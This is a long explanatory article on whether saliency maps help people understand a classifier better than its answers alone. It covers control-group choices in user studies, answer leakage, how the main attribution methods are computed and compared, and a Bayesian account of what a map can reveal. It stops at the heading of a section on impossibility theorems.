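# Do saliency maps help people understand a model better than seeing its answers alone?

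## What a saliency map shows and what it is compared with

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output and shows the scores as a picture or highlighting. The parts may be pixels in a photograph, words in a paragraph or columns in a row of a table. The map is also called an attribution map, or a heatmap because it usually shows high-scoring parts in warm colours. Developers use saliency maps to examine models whose calculations are too large for anyone to follow, hoping that the maps will help people understand the model better. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) collects 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, published between 2016 and 2024, most with laypeople as participants.

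A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label photographs of animals as "wolf" or "husky". The class it picks is its prediction, or answer. Most classifiers also give each class a confidence score between 0 and 1 and pick the class with the highest score. A score of 0.95 for "wolf" is a strong result for that class, but it does not guarantee that the model is right 95 times in 100.

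Suppose a classifier labels a picture "wolf". One person sees only the picture and the label. Another also sees a heatmap, whose red patch lies on the snow behind the animal and hardly touches the animal itself. The heatmap gives the second person a clue that much of the model's evidence for "wolf" came from the background. Perhaps most wolves in the training photographs stood on snow. Snow would then be a spurious cue, a feature that went with the right label in the training data but does not define the class. The classifier would probably label a husky on snow "wolf" as well.

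### "Where" without "what"

The map marks the area that influenced the model's answer, but not which property of that area mattered. The red patch would look the same whether the classifier responded to whiteness, a smooth texture or the absence of grass. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map that highlights an animal's ear. The viewer still has to find out whether the ear mattered because it was pointed, narrow or broad at the base.

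In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), participants looked at a curve with one stretch highlighted and predicted whether a simulated classifier would label it A or B. A peak in the decisive stretch meant A and a valley meant B, but the highlighting was the same for both, so participants had to work out the rule themselves during 20 practice rounds with feedback. Even when the highlighting was in exactly the right place, they averaged 69% on the test, where guessing gives 50%, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern afterwards. Every group saw highlighting, so the experiment did not measure how well people would have done with the answers alone.

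A map can also explain something other than what the viewer wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps for "why this class?" from maps for "why this class rather than that one?". The two kinds may highlight different regions of the same photograph. *SketchXplain* (2026) repeats the complaint about missing content, saying that heatmaps "often fail to convey meaningful semantics", and proposes line drawings instead.

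### The comparison groups

To test whether the heatmap over the snow helps, an experimenter needs a comparison group that doesn't see it, and has to decide what that group sees instead. Suppose every participant studies 20 photographs and then predicts, without any aids, what the classifier will call 20 new ones. The groups differ only in what accompanies the first 20 photographs. All figures in this table are invented.

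| Group | Shown with each study photograph | Correct predictions | Lead of the saliency-map group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 55% | +17 points |
| Answer-only | The model's answer | 70% | +2 points |
| Answer and confidence score | "Wolf, 0.95" | 73% | −1 point |
| Answer and placebo map | The answer and a map unrelated to the model | 66% | +6 points |
| Answer and another explanation | The answer and similar photographs from the training data | 77% | −5 points |
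| Answer and saliency map | The answer and the real map | 72% | |

The map group scores 72% throughout. A paper that compared it only with the unaided group would report a large benefit, and a paper that compared it with the group shown similar photographs would report a loss. Real studies vary in the same way, and Müller concludes that the apparent usefulness of maps depends heavily on the control condition. The weakest control she found was random guessing. Kim and colleagues (2022), for instance, showed people an image with four candidate classes under neutral names such as "class 1", each with its own map. Only the maps distinguished the classes, so people with maps unsurprisingly did better than random guessing.

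The fair baseline for measuring what the map itself contributes is the answer-only condition, in which people see the input and the answer but no explanation. This is because people can learn about a model from its answers alone. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare the learner to a student who wants to predict a university admissions committee's decisions. By studying past applications and their outcomes, the student will get better at predicting the next decision, even if the committee never gives a reason. If the committee does give reasons, their value is how much they improve the student's predictions beyond that.

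Colin and colleagues measured how much answers can teach. One of their groups saw leaves from two plant families, each with the classifier's answer and nothing else. After five examples these people predicted the classifier correctly on 70.1% of new leaves, after ten on 76.8% and after fifteen on 78.6%. That is almost 29 points above a coin toss, without a single map. (It does not always happen: with two similar species of fox, the answer-only group started at 58.8% and was back at 58.8% after fifteen examples.) The researchers therefore score each attribution method, the procedure that computes a map, by a ratio:

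$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with answers and maps}}{\text{accuracy after training with answers alone}}$$

A value of 1 means that the maps added nothing.

Comparing people who see a map with people who have no AI help cannot isolate the effect of the map, because the people with a map also see the model's answer. Müller excluded several studies of target detection from her review because they mixed the benefit of the maps with the benefit of the AI itself.

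A reasonable objection to the answer-only baseline is that people may pay more attention simply because a colourful map gives them something extra to look at. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) cites evidence that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one, and for this reason discusses uninformative explanations as a baseline. A placebo map would be such a baseline, because it looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model.

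Colin and colleagues took their placebo from vision science, where a "saliency map" marks the parts of a scene that draw human eyes first. A program can estimate this kind of map from the image alone, without a classifier. It looks much like a heatmap from an attribution method, which makes it a good placebo but also causes confusion in the literature. In their experiment with wolves and huskies, the placebo group finished at 61.4%, slightly below the answer-only group's 62.9%. With the leaves, it finished slightly above, at 80.2% against 78.6%, so extra attention does not seem to have helped much. But a placebo can also mislead people, and a real map may then beat it without helping more than the answer alone, so a placebo group is best used alongside an answer-only group. The checklist for experimenters in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) lists both a baseline without explanations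 and, for studies that compare methods, a baseline with other explanations such as random ones.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) ran a placebo test with written explanations instead of maps. Participants judged the size of a model's error, and every condition included numerical feature attributions. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with a genuine one and 45.8% with one from a different case. These differences were well within chance. Confidence rose with the genuine explanation and, slightly less clearly, with the mismatched one.

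Control groups that get "no explanation" see different things in different studies. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), the control group saw the model's output and confidence, and could rewrite the text and watch both change. Participants in that study saw the model's predictions for about 225 different texts on average. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed learners the correct labels next to the model's predictions, which reveals the model's mistakes. Colin and colleagues left the correct labels out because they thought the labels could bias people. When the control group gets more information about the model, a saliency map has less to add.

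### Three goals

Someone who has seen the heatmap over the snow could use it to predict the model's answers, to do the task with the model's help, or to learn the task from the model. Studies often treat success at one of these as evidence about the others, but they can require different answers to the same image. Given a photo of a husky on snow, a person predicting the classifier should answer "wolf". A person naming the animal with the classifier's answer on the screen should answer "husky", and the map helps only if it makes them distrust the classifier's answer. Accepting a model's wrong answer is called overreliance, a standard worry in these studies. For a person learning to tell the two animals apart without the classifier, a map over the muzzle might be useful, but a map over the snow would not.

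In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish between $f$, the rule that gives the true label of every input, and $g$, the rule that the model follows. The model's errors are the inputs where $f(x) \neq g(x)$. A person may understand one rule well and the other poorly. The researchers sorted 32 studies by whether they measured people's understanding of $f$, of $g$ or of the errors, and knew of no other quantitative behavioural measure of understanding. When there are only two classes and people can see the model's answer, knowing whether that answer is wrong is equivalent to knowing the true label.

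The goal also affects which extra controls make sense. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system has good reason to include a group of doctors working without it, since the hospital wants to know how much the whole system helps its doctors. It should also look at the model's accuracy with no doctor involved. Neither comparison shows whether the saliency maps themselves help.

Understanding a model is closest to the first goal, predicting it, but it also involves other abilities. In the study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the classifier accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Prediction has the advantage that an experimenter can score it.

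### Simulatability and answer leakage

This measure, called simulatability, is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two tests of it. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the model's output for one input and reasons about how that output would change. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to say what would have to change for the output to change. Hase and Bansal instead edit the input themselves and ask for the new output, because free-form edits are laborious to collect. For the wolf picture, one such question would be what the classifier outputs once grass replaces the snow.

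In forward simulation, a heatmap can reveal the model's answer without helping people understand the model. Suppose the heatmap covers the background whenever the answer is "wolf" and the animal whenever the answer is "husky". Anyone who sees the heatmap during the test can read the answer from it without knowing why the classifier works as it does. Pruthi and colleagues give a simple example, an "explanation" that highlights the first word of a text when the output is 0 and the second word when the output is 1. People would get a perfect score once they noticed the pattern. Some genuine explanations reveal the answer more directly. For example, the display that comes with LIME, a widely used attribution method, includes the model's predicted probability. Since leakage tends to raise an explanation's score, it casts more doubt on a reported gain than on a reported failure.

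The most common remedy is to show explanations while people learn and withhold them during the test. People must then remember what they learned, which participants told Hase and Bansal was hard. Colin and colleagues let people look back at examples during the test, and Arora and colleagues put a test item after every two training items. Baer and colleagues kept the heatmaps on screen but placed the decisive stretch at random, so that its position didn't reveal the class.

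Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for leakage by arithmetic, in work on written explanations. For each item they take the observer's success with the input and the explanation, and subtract the success with the input alone. They then split the items by whether the observer can name the output from the explanation alone, average the gain within each half, and give the two halves equal weight:

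$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{nonleaking}}\right)$$

If 80 out of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 don't raise it at all, the plain average gain is 24 points. The adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 15. A leak does not by itself make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

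In counterfactual simulation, the explanation is less likely to give away the answer, because it explains the model's answer to one input and the predictor is asked about another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a similar test for language models that answer questions about a passage. The predictor is given one question with the model's answer and predicts the model's answer to another question on the same passage, then repeats the task with an explanation of the first answer added. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation adds to seeing the answer alone. However, the predictor is also a language model, so the result is at best indirect evidence about people.

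## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map explains one of a classifier's class scores, usually the highest. This score is written $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the input, for example the brightness of each pixel. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) sorts attribution methods into gradient-based methods, internal methods that use the values inside the network, and black-box methods that change the input and watch the output.

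### Gradients

The simplest map shows how much the class score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is the partial derivative of the score, and the list of derivatives for all pixels is the gradient:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps with backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. The program runs the network forward once to get the score, then works backwards through the layers once to get the derivatives of the score with respect to all the pixel values. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value.

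A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, the derivative for feature $i$ is the weight $w_i$, but the feature adds $w_i x_i$ to the score. Gradient × input applies this idea to networks by scoring each feature $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, though for a network the product only approximates the contribution. It also gives any feature with a value of 0 a score of 0, however much the classifier relies on it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a black ball on a white background, where the ball scores 0 if black is encoded as 0.

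Gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes $m$ copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

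Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare with, so they judged the pictures by eye. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the photograph made little further visible difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. The cleaner picture therefore describes how the model behaves on average on images close to the photograph.

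### Integrated Gradients

Gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off, a problem called saturation. If half the snow in a photograph is enough for a classifier to give "wolf" a probability near 100%, slightly more or less snow barely changes that probability, so the gradient is close to zero even though the snow produced the answer.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids it by comparing the input with a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. For photographs this could be a black image. The program fades the photograph in from black in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the reference:

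$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the score for "wolf" is 0.95 for the photograph and 0.01 for the black image, the pixel scores sum to 0.94. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. If the computed scores don't sum to about 0.94, it used too few steps.

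The scores depend on the reference. With a black reference, $x_i - x'_i = 0$ for every black pixel, so black pixels always score 0 and the black ball disappears from this map too. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which replacing an all-zero reference with the average input reversed the sign of most features' scores.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

A convolutional network, the usual image classifier of the 2010s, slides small pattern detectors over the image. Each detector, or channel, produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where it found its pattern. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that combines the grids of the last convolutional layer:

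1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients over each grid. This gives channel $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$.
3. Add up the grids $A^k$, each multiplied by its weight.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU, so that only evidence for the class remains.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph (upsampling).

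$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Suppose one channel responds to snow and has weight 0.6 for "wolf", and another responds to fur and has weight −0.2. A cell on the snow, with activations 2 and 0, scores 1.2. A cell on the animal, with activations 0 and 3, scores −0.6, which ReLU changes to 0. The heatmap is therefore red on the snow and blank on the animal.

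Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because the grid is coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the grid for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The exact edge of a red patch therefore means little. The scores also don't add up to the change in the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down in proportion to what each lower unit $i$ contributed to it, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$:

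$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient × input when all activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. Later versions of LRP change the rule, for example by giving extra weight to positive contributions, and no longer reduce to gradient × input.

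### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion needs no calculus. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The score of patch $p$ is the drop that covering it causes:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

If covering a patch of snow with a grey square lowers the classifier's score for "wolf" from 0.95 to 0.40, the saliency map gives that patch a value of 0.55. Part of the drop may come from the square itself, because the classifier's training images probably never showed an animal beside a grey square.

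LIME removes many parts at once, in random combinations. For a photograph it first divides the image into patches of similar colour. It then makes many versions with some patches missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. With $z_i = 1$ if patch $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $x_z$ for the resulting image, LIME looks for the numbers $b$ and $w_i$ that minimise

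$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - b - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original. LIME usually also adds a penalty that keeps the number of patches in the formula small. The fitted $w_i$ are the importance scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present,

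$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values also sum to the total change in output. Because $n$ features have $2^n$ combinations, more than a million for 20 features, programs estimate the values from a sample of combinations. KernelSHAP, a common estimator, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but chooses the weights $\pi(z)$ so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

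All three methods need a value to replace a missing feature. For a table of houses, the program could replace the floor area with that of another house chosen at random, but this may produce a house with ten rooms and 40 square metres. It could instead draw a floor area typical of ten-room houses, but then the method also credits the number of rooms for what it indicates about the area. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent, and that researchers disagree about which is better.

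### A worked example

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network to show where gradients and occlusion fail. Its output is the sum of two inputs, but never more than 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

Let $x_1$ stand for snow to the left of the animal and $x_2$ for snow to the right, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. There is snow on both sides, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. At the reference (0, 0), the output is 0.

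- **Gradient.** At (1, 1) the sum is 2, far above the cap, so a tiny change to either input leaves the output at 1. Both derivatives are 0, and so is gradient × input.
- **Occlusion.** Removing the snow on the left gives $f(0,1) = 1$. The drop is $1 - 1 = 0$, and the same holds for the right.
- **Integrated Gradients.** Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both inputs equal $\alpha$, and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each derivative is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Multiplied by the change in the input, which is 1, this gives 0.5 to each feature.
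- **Shapley values.** Whichever patch arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each patch comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$.
- **LIME.** If all four combinations count equally, the best linear fit gives each patch 0.5. If the intact input has weight 1, the inputs with one patch missing 0.5 each and the empty input 0.1, each patch gets only 0.2.

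| Method | Score for each patch | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Effect of a tiny change to the patch |
| Occlusion | 0 | Effect of removing this patch and keeping the other |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | Share of the rise in output as both patches fade in together |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | Average effect of adding the patch, over all orders |
| LIME | 0.2 or 0.5 | Slope of a linear fit, depending on the weights |

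None of these numbers is wrong, because each method measures something different about the same output. Occlusion tests whether the classifier would still output "wolf" without the snow on the left, and it correctly gives 0 because the answer wouldn't change. Giving 0.5 each makes more sense for explaining where the rise from 0 to 1 came from, since two zeros would suggest that the snow had nothing to do with it.

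Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, whose output at (1, 1) is also 1 but falls to 0 if either patch is missing. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give 0.5 to each patch, while occlusion now gives 1 to each. A person who sees two equally red patches on an Integrated Gradients map therefore can't tell whether the classifier needs both or whether either one alone is enough. They would need to know this for counterfactual simulation, which means predicting the output after an edit.

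Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the reference to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because changing either value alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

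Saliency methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, even outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods use the same settings, such as the reference and the way of removing features.

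### From scores to colours

Turning the scores into colours requires several more choices. The first is how to handle negative scores. The program can show them in a second colour, drop them or take their absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs of everyday objects. Their explanation is that the sign often depends on the context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though the ball matters equally in both.

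A few pixels often have far higher scores than the rest. If they set the top of the colour scale, almost everything else turns black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. The program then usually rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, assigns each value a colour, often from blue to red, and lays the semi-transparent result over the photograph.

Rescaling each map separately removes information about how large its scores were. A map whose highest score is 0.01 looks just as red as one whose highest score is 5, so the viewer can't tell from the colours whether the highlighted region mattered a lot or only a little. Two experiments that use the same attribution method can also show their participants quite different pictures.

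### "Why this class?" and "why this class rather than that one?"

The maps so far are pointwise, meaning they explain the score of one class without regard to the others. A contrastive map explains the difference between two scores, $f_{\text{wolf}}(x) - f_{\text{husky}}(x)$. Suppose that in the photograph of a husky on snow, the fur adds 4 points to both scores, the snow adds 3 points to "wolf" only, and the muzzle adds 1 point to "husky" only. The classifier picks "wolf" by 7 points to 5. The pointwise map for "wolf" is brightest on the fur. In the contrastive map, the fur drops to 0, the muzzle gets −1, and the snow keeps its 3 points, which makes it obvious that the snow decided between the two classes.

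With signed gradients, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, a contrastive map is one class's scores minus the other's. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the ReLU step, because ReLU discards the evidence against each class. For photographs with two animals, Smilkov and colleagues rescaled the "cat" and "dog" maps, subtracted one from the other and coloured the result from blue through grey to red.

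A saliency map computed from a class's probability instead of its raw score also depends on the scores of the other classes. The gradient of the log probability equals the gradient of the class's own score minus the average of the score gradients for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores to generate images typical of a class because a class's probability can rise just from the other scores falling.

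*Rethinking Saliency Maps* also distinguishes maps by how broad the class is. A map for "why husky?" may highlight the fur pattern or the blue eyes, while a map for "why dog?" would highlight features that dogs share. One photograph of a sports car can therefore have separate maps for "why a sports car?", "why not a convertible?", "why not any other car?" and "why a car at all?".

### Text and vision-language models

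Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers. A gradient method scores every number in the list and then combines the scores, for instance by adding them, to colour the word. Integrated Gradients can use a list of zeros as its reference. Occlusion and LIME delete words or replace them with a neutral token, which can leave a sentence that no one would write.

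A text classifier has one output to explain, but a chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own probability. A map can explain a single token, such as "Paris" in a sentence about France, so a long answer may have hundreds of maps. A map can also explain the combined log probability of the whole answer.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, offer a shortcut. At each layer they compute attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from every other token. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, turn patches of the image into tokens as well, so the weights from the answer to the patches already form a map. As information mixes from layer to layer, a method called attention rollout multiplies the weight matrices $A^{(l)}$ of all $L$ layers:

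$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(l)} + I}{2}$$

The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information each token carries forward from itself. An attention weight measures how much the model draws on a patch, not how much that patch affects the answer. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain anything, and some newer methods combine the weights with gradients.

*AnswerMap* (2026) builds a map from the model's answers alone. The program cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows the model each strip separately, asking whether the thing named in the user's query is present. It reads off the probability of "yes" as against "no", and the score of each cell is the product for the row and column that cross there:

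$$M_{ij} = p^{\text{row}}_i \cdot p^{\text{col}}_j$$

Each cell's score is its row's score multiplied by its column's score. If a row gets 0.9 and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. If the column gets 0.1 instead, the cell scores only 0.09. Scoring all 64 cells this way takes 16 queries, one for each row and column, whereas occlusion needs 65, one for each covered cell and one for the full image. But if the object appears at both the top left and the bottom right, the map also highlights the two empty corners.

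Occlusion tests whether the model needs a region when it can see everything else, while AnswerMap tests whether a strip is enough by itself. In the example with two patches of snow, either of which is enough, occlusion scores both 0, but testing each patch alone would give both a high score. However, AnswerMap's strips show where the model recognises something when asked about it directly, which may not be what produced its original answer. *AnswerMap* checked this by greying out the highest-scoring eighth of the image. On questions about text in photographs, this changed 53% of the answers that had been correct, compared with 8% for random regions of the same size. The paper tested only models, so it offers no evidence on whether these maps help people understand a model better.

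### Access and cost

| Method | Access needed | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, Grad-CAM, LRP | Model internals | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Model internals | About 50 gradient computations |
| Integrated Gradients | Model internals | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Attention weights | Model internals | One forward pass |
| Occlusion | Output scores | One run per patch, plus one for the full input |
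| LIME, KernelSHAP | Output scores | One run per sampled combination |
| Exact Shapley values | Output scores | $2^n$ runs |
| AnswerMap | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 16 queries for an 8 × 8 map |

*AnswerMap* timed several methods on one graphics processor. For a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, computing a map took 0.07 seconds using attention weights from a single layer, 0.18 seconds using a method that combines attention with gradients, 0.41 seconds using AnswerMap, and 1.80 seconds using occlusion. For a model with 30 billion parameters, AnswerMap took 1.25 seconds and occlusion took 5.90 seconds.

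For someone examining a single photograph, even a six-second wait is hardly a problem, and access to the model matters more than speed. A company can compute any of these maps for its own model, but outsiders can usually reach a commercial model only through an interface that returns its outputs, so they can't use gradients, Grad-CAM or attention weights. AnswerMap ran on GPT-6-sol, a closed OpenAI model, because the interface returned token probabilities. If a provider withholds those too, an outsider can still cover parts of the image and see whether the written answer changes, but the resulting map is much cruder.

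## What a map can tell a reader that the answer cannot

A saliency map depends only on the model and the input, so someone who knew exactly how the model worked could predict the map and would learn nothing from it. Most people know far less. They have seen some of the model's answers, which several different rules could have produced. A map helps them if it is more likely under one of these rules than under another.

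### Snow or animal?

Suppose a person has watched the classifier label 20 photographs of wolves on snow, all as "wolf". The person thinks the classifier relies on either the animal or the snow, and gives each rule a probability of 50%. Both rules predict "wolf" for all 20 photographs, so the answers don't change the probabilities, and neither would the answers for another 2,000 photographs of wolves on snow.

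Then the person sees a map with most of its red on the snow. Assume that such a map appears with probability 0.9 if the classifier uses the snow and 0.1 if it uses the animal. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{snow} \mid \text{map}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

One map has raised the person's probability from 50% to 90%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, which describes how well the method distinguishes the two rules. If the method highlighted snow equally often under both rules, the map would leave the probability unchanged, however convincing it looked. A second map highlighting the snow would raise the probability to almost 99% if its errors were independent of the first map's. They may well not be, since a method that wrongly favours bright backgrounds will do so in both photographs.

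| Evidence | Probability if the classifier uses the snow | Probability if it uses the animal | Belief in the snow rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" for a wolf on snow | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Map on the snow, from a method that tracks the model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Map on the snow, from a method that ignores the model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| "Wolf" for a husky on snow | 1 | 0 | 100% |

As the last row shows, an answer can be more informative than the map if the person can choose the photograph, here a husky on snow. The map therefore has an advantage only when the person can't run this test or hasn't thought of it. The second case is probably common. Someone who never suspected that the snow mattered has no reason to look for a photograph of a husky on snow, and a map might give them the idea.

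A saliency map doesn't help a reader tell which of two rules a model uses when both rules rely on the same region of the image. For example, a model might identify wolves by the whiteness of the snow or by its texture, and the map would highlight the snow in either case. The model's answer for a photograph of a wolf on white gravel would be more useful, because the gravel is white but doesn't have the texture of snow.

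### The value of an explanation to an ideal reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Their first result seems to contradict the wolf example. Let $R$ be the expected payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker, $X$ the input, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $Z$ the explanation. Then

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

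The proof assumes that the explanation is a fixed function of the input and the answer, so someone who has both and makes perfect use of them gains nothing from also seeing the explanation. This assumption holds when there is only one possible model. In the wolf example there are two, and the same photograph and answer can come with different maps, so the result doesn't apply.

In one such case, Guo and colleagues trained two text classifiers, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. They then had a language model, rather than a person, decide which of the two had produced a given explanation. The explanations listed the classifier's internal features instead of highlighting words. Three features carried almost all the information needed to tell the classifiers apart, but the language model used little of it. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features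 and 4 points with five.

An explanation might also help people by saving them effort, even if they could in principle have worked everything out from the input. Guo and colleagues define an explanation's behavioural value as the gain people actually get from it over a group shown only the answer. They estimated this value from an earlier experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than what the highlighting revealed about the model.

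### Why human knowledge matters

Chen and colleagues study what a person can learn from an explanation of a single input. They prove that an explanation can help people guess the model's answer when they don't see it. They also prove that when people do see the answer, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot help them find the true label or notice that the model is wrong, unless they have some knowledge of the task.

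Their illustration is an alien who can't read any human language. The alien sees that a classifier has put an article in the sports category, with the word "basketball" highlighted. It can learn that the classifier associates this string of symbols with the category, but not whether the association makes sense, because it doesn't know what sport is. A person who sees a red patch on the snow behind a husky labelled "wolf" can tell that the association makes no sense, because they know that snow doesn't turn a dog into a wolf.

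The second theorem assumes that the model's answer is the best prediction it can make from the input, so the explanation can't contain a better one. It also applies to one input at a time. Once people see the model's answer, they know its output for that input, but they may still learn what it would output for others. The theorem therefore limits how maps can improve decisions, but it doesn't imply that maps fail to teach people how a model works.

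Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, which they say does not directly validate the theorems. Participants used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They all saw a made-up model's answer, with one of the two features highlighted as important. For 106 participants, the features were called only "A" and "B", which kept them from using most of what they knew about the task. These people agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% among those who saw the real names. The researchers also looked at 70 participants who believed that age and education both raised income and that education mattered more. When the model's prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 91% of the time if education was highlighted and 84% if age was. The highlighting thus changed how readily people accepted the same predictions,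 but no group saw the answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether the highlighting helped.

### Impossibility theorems

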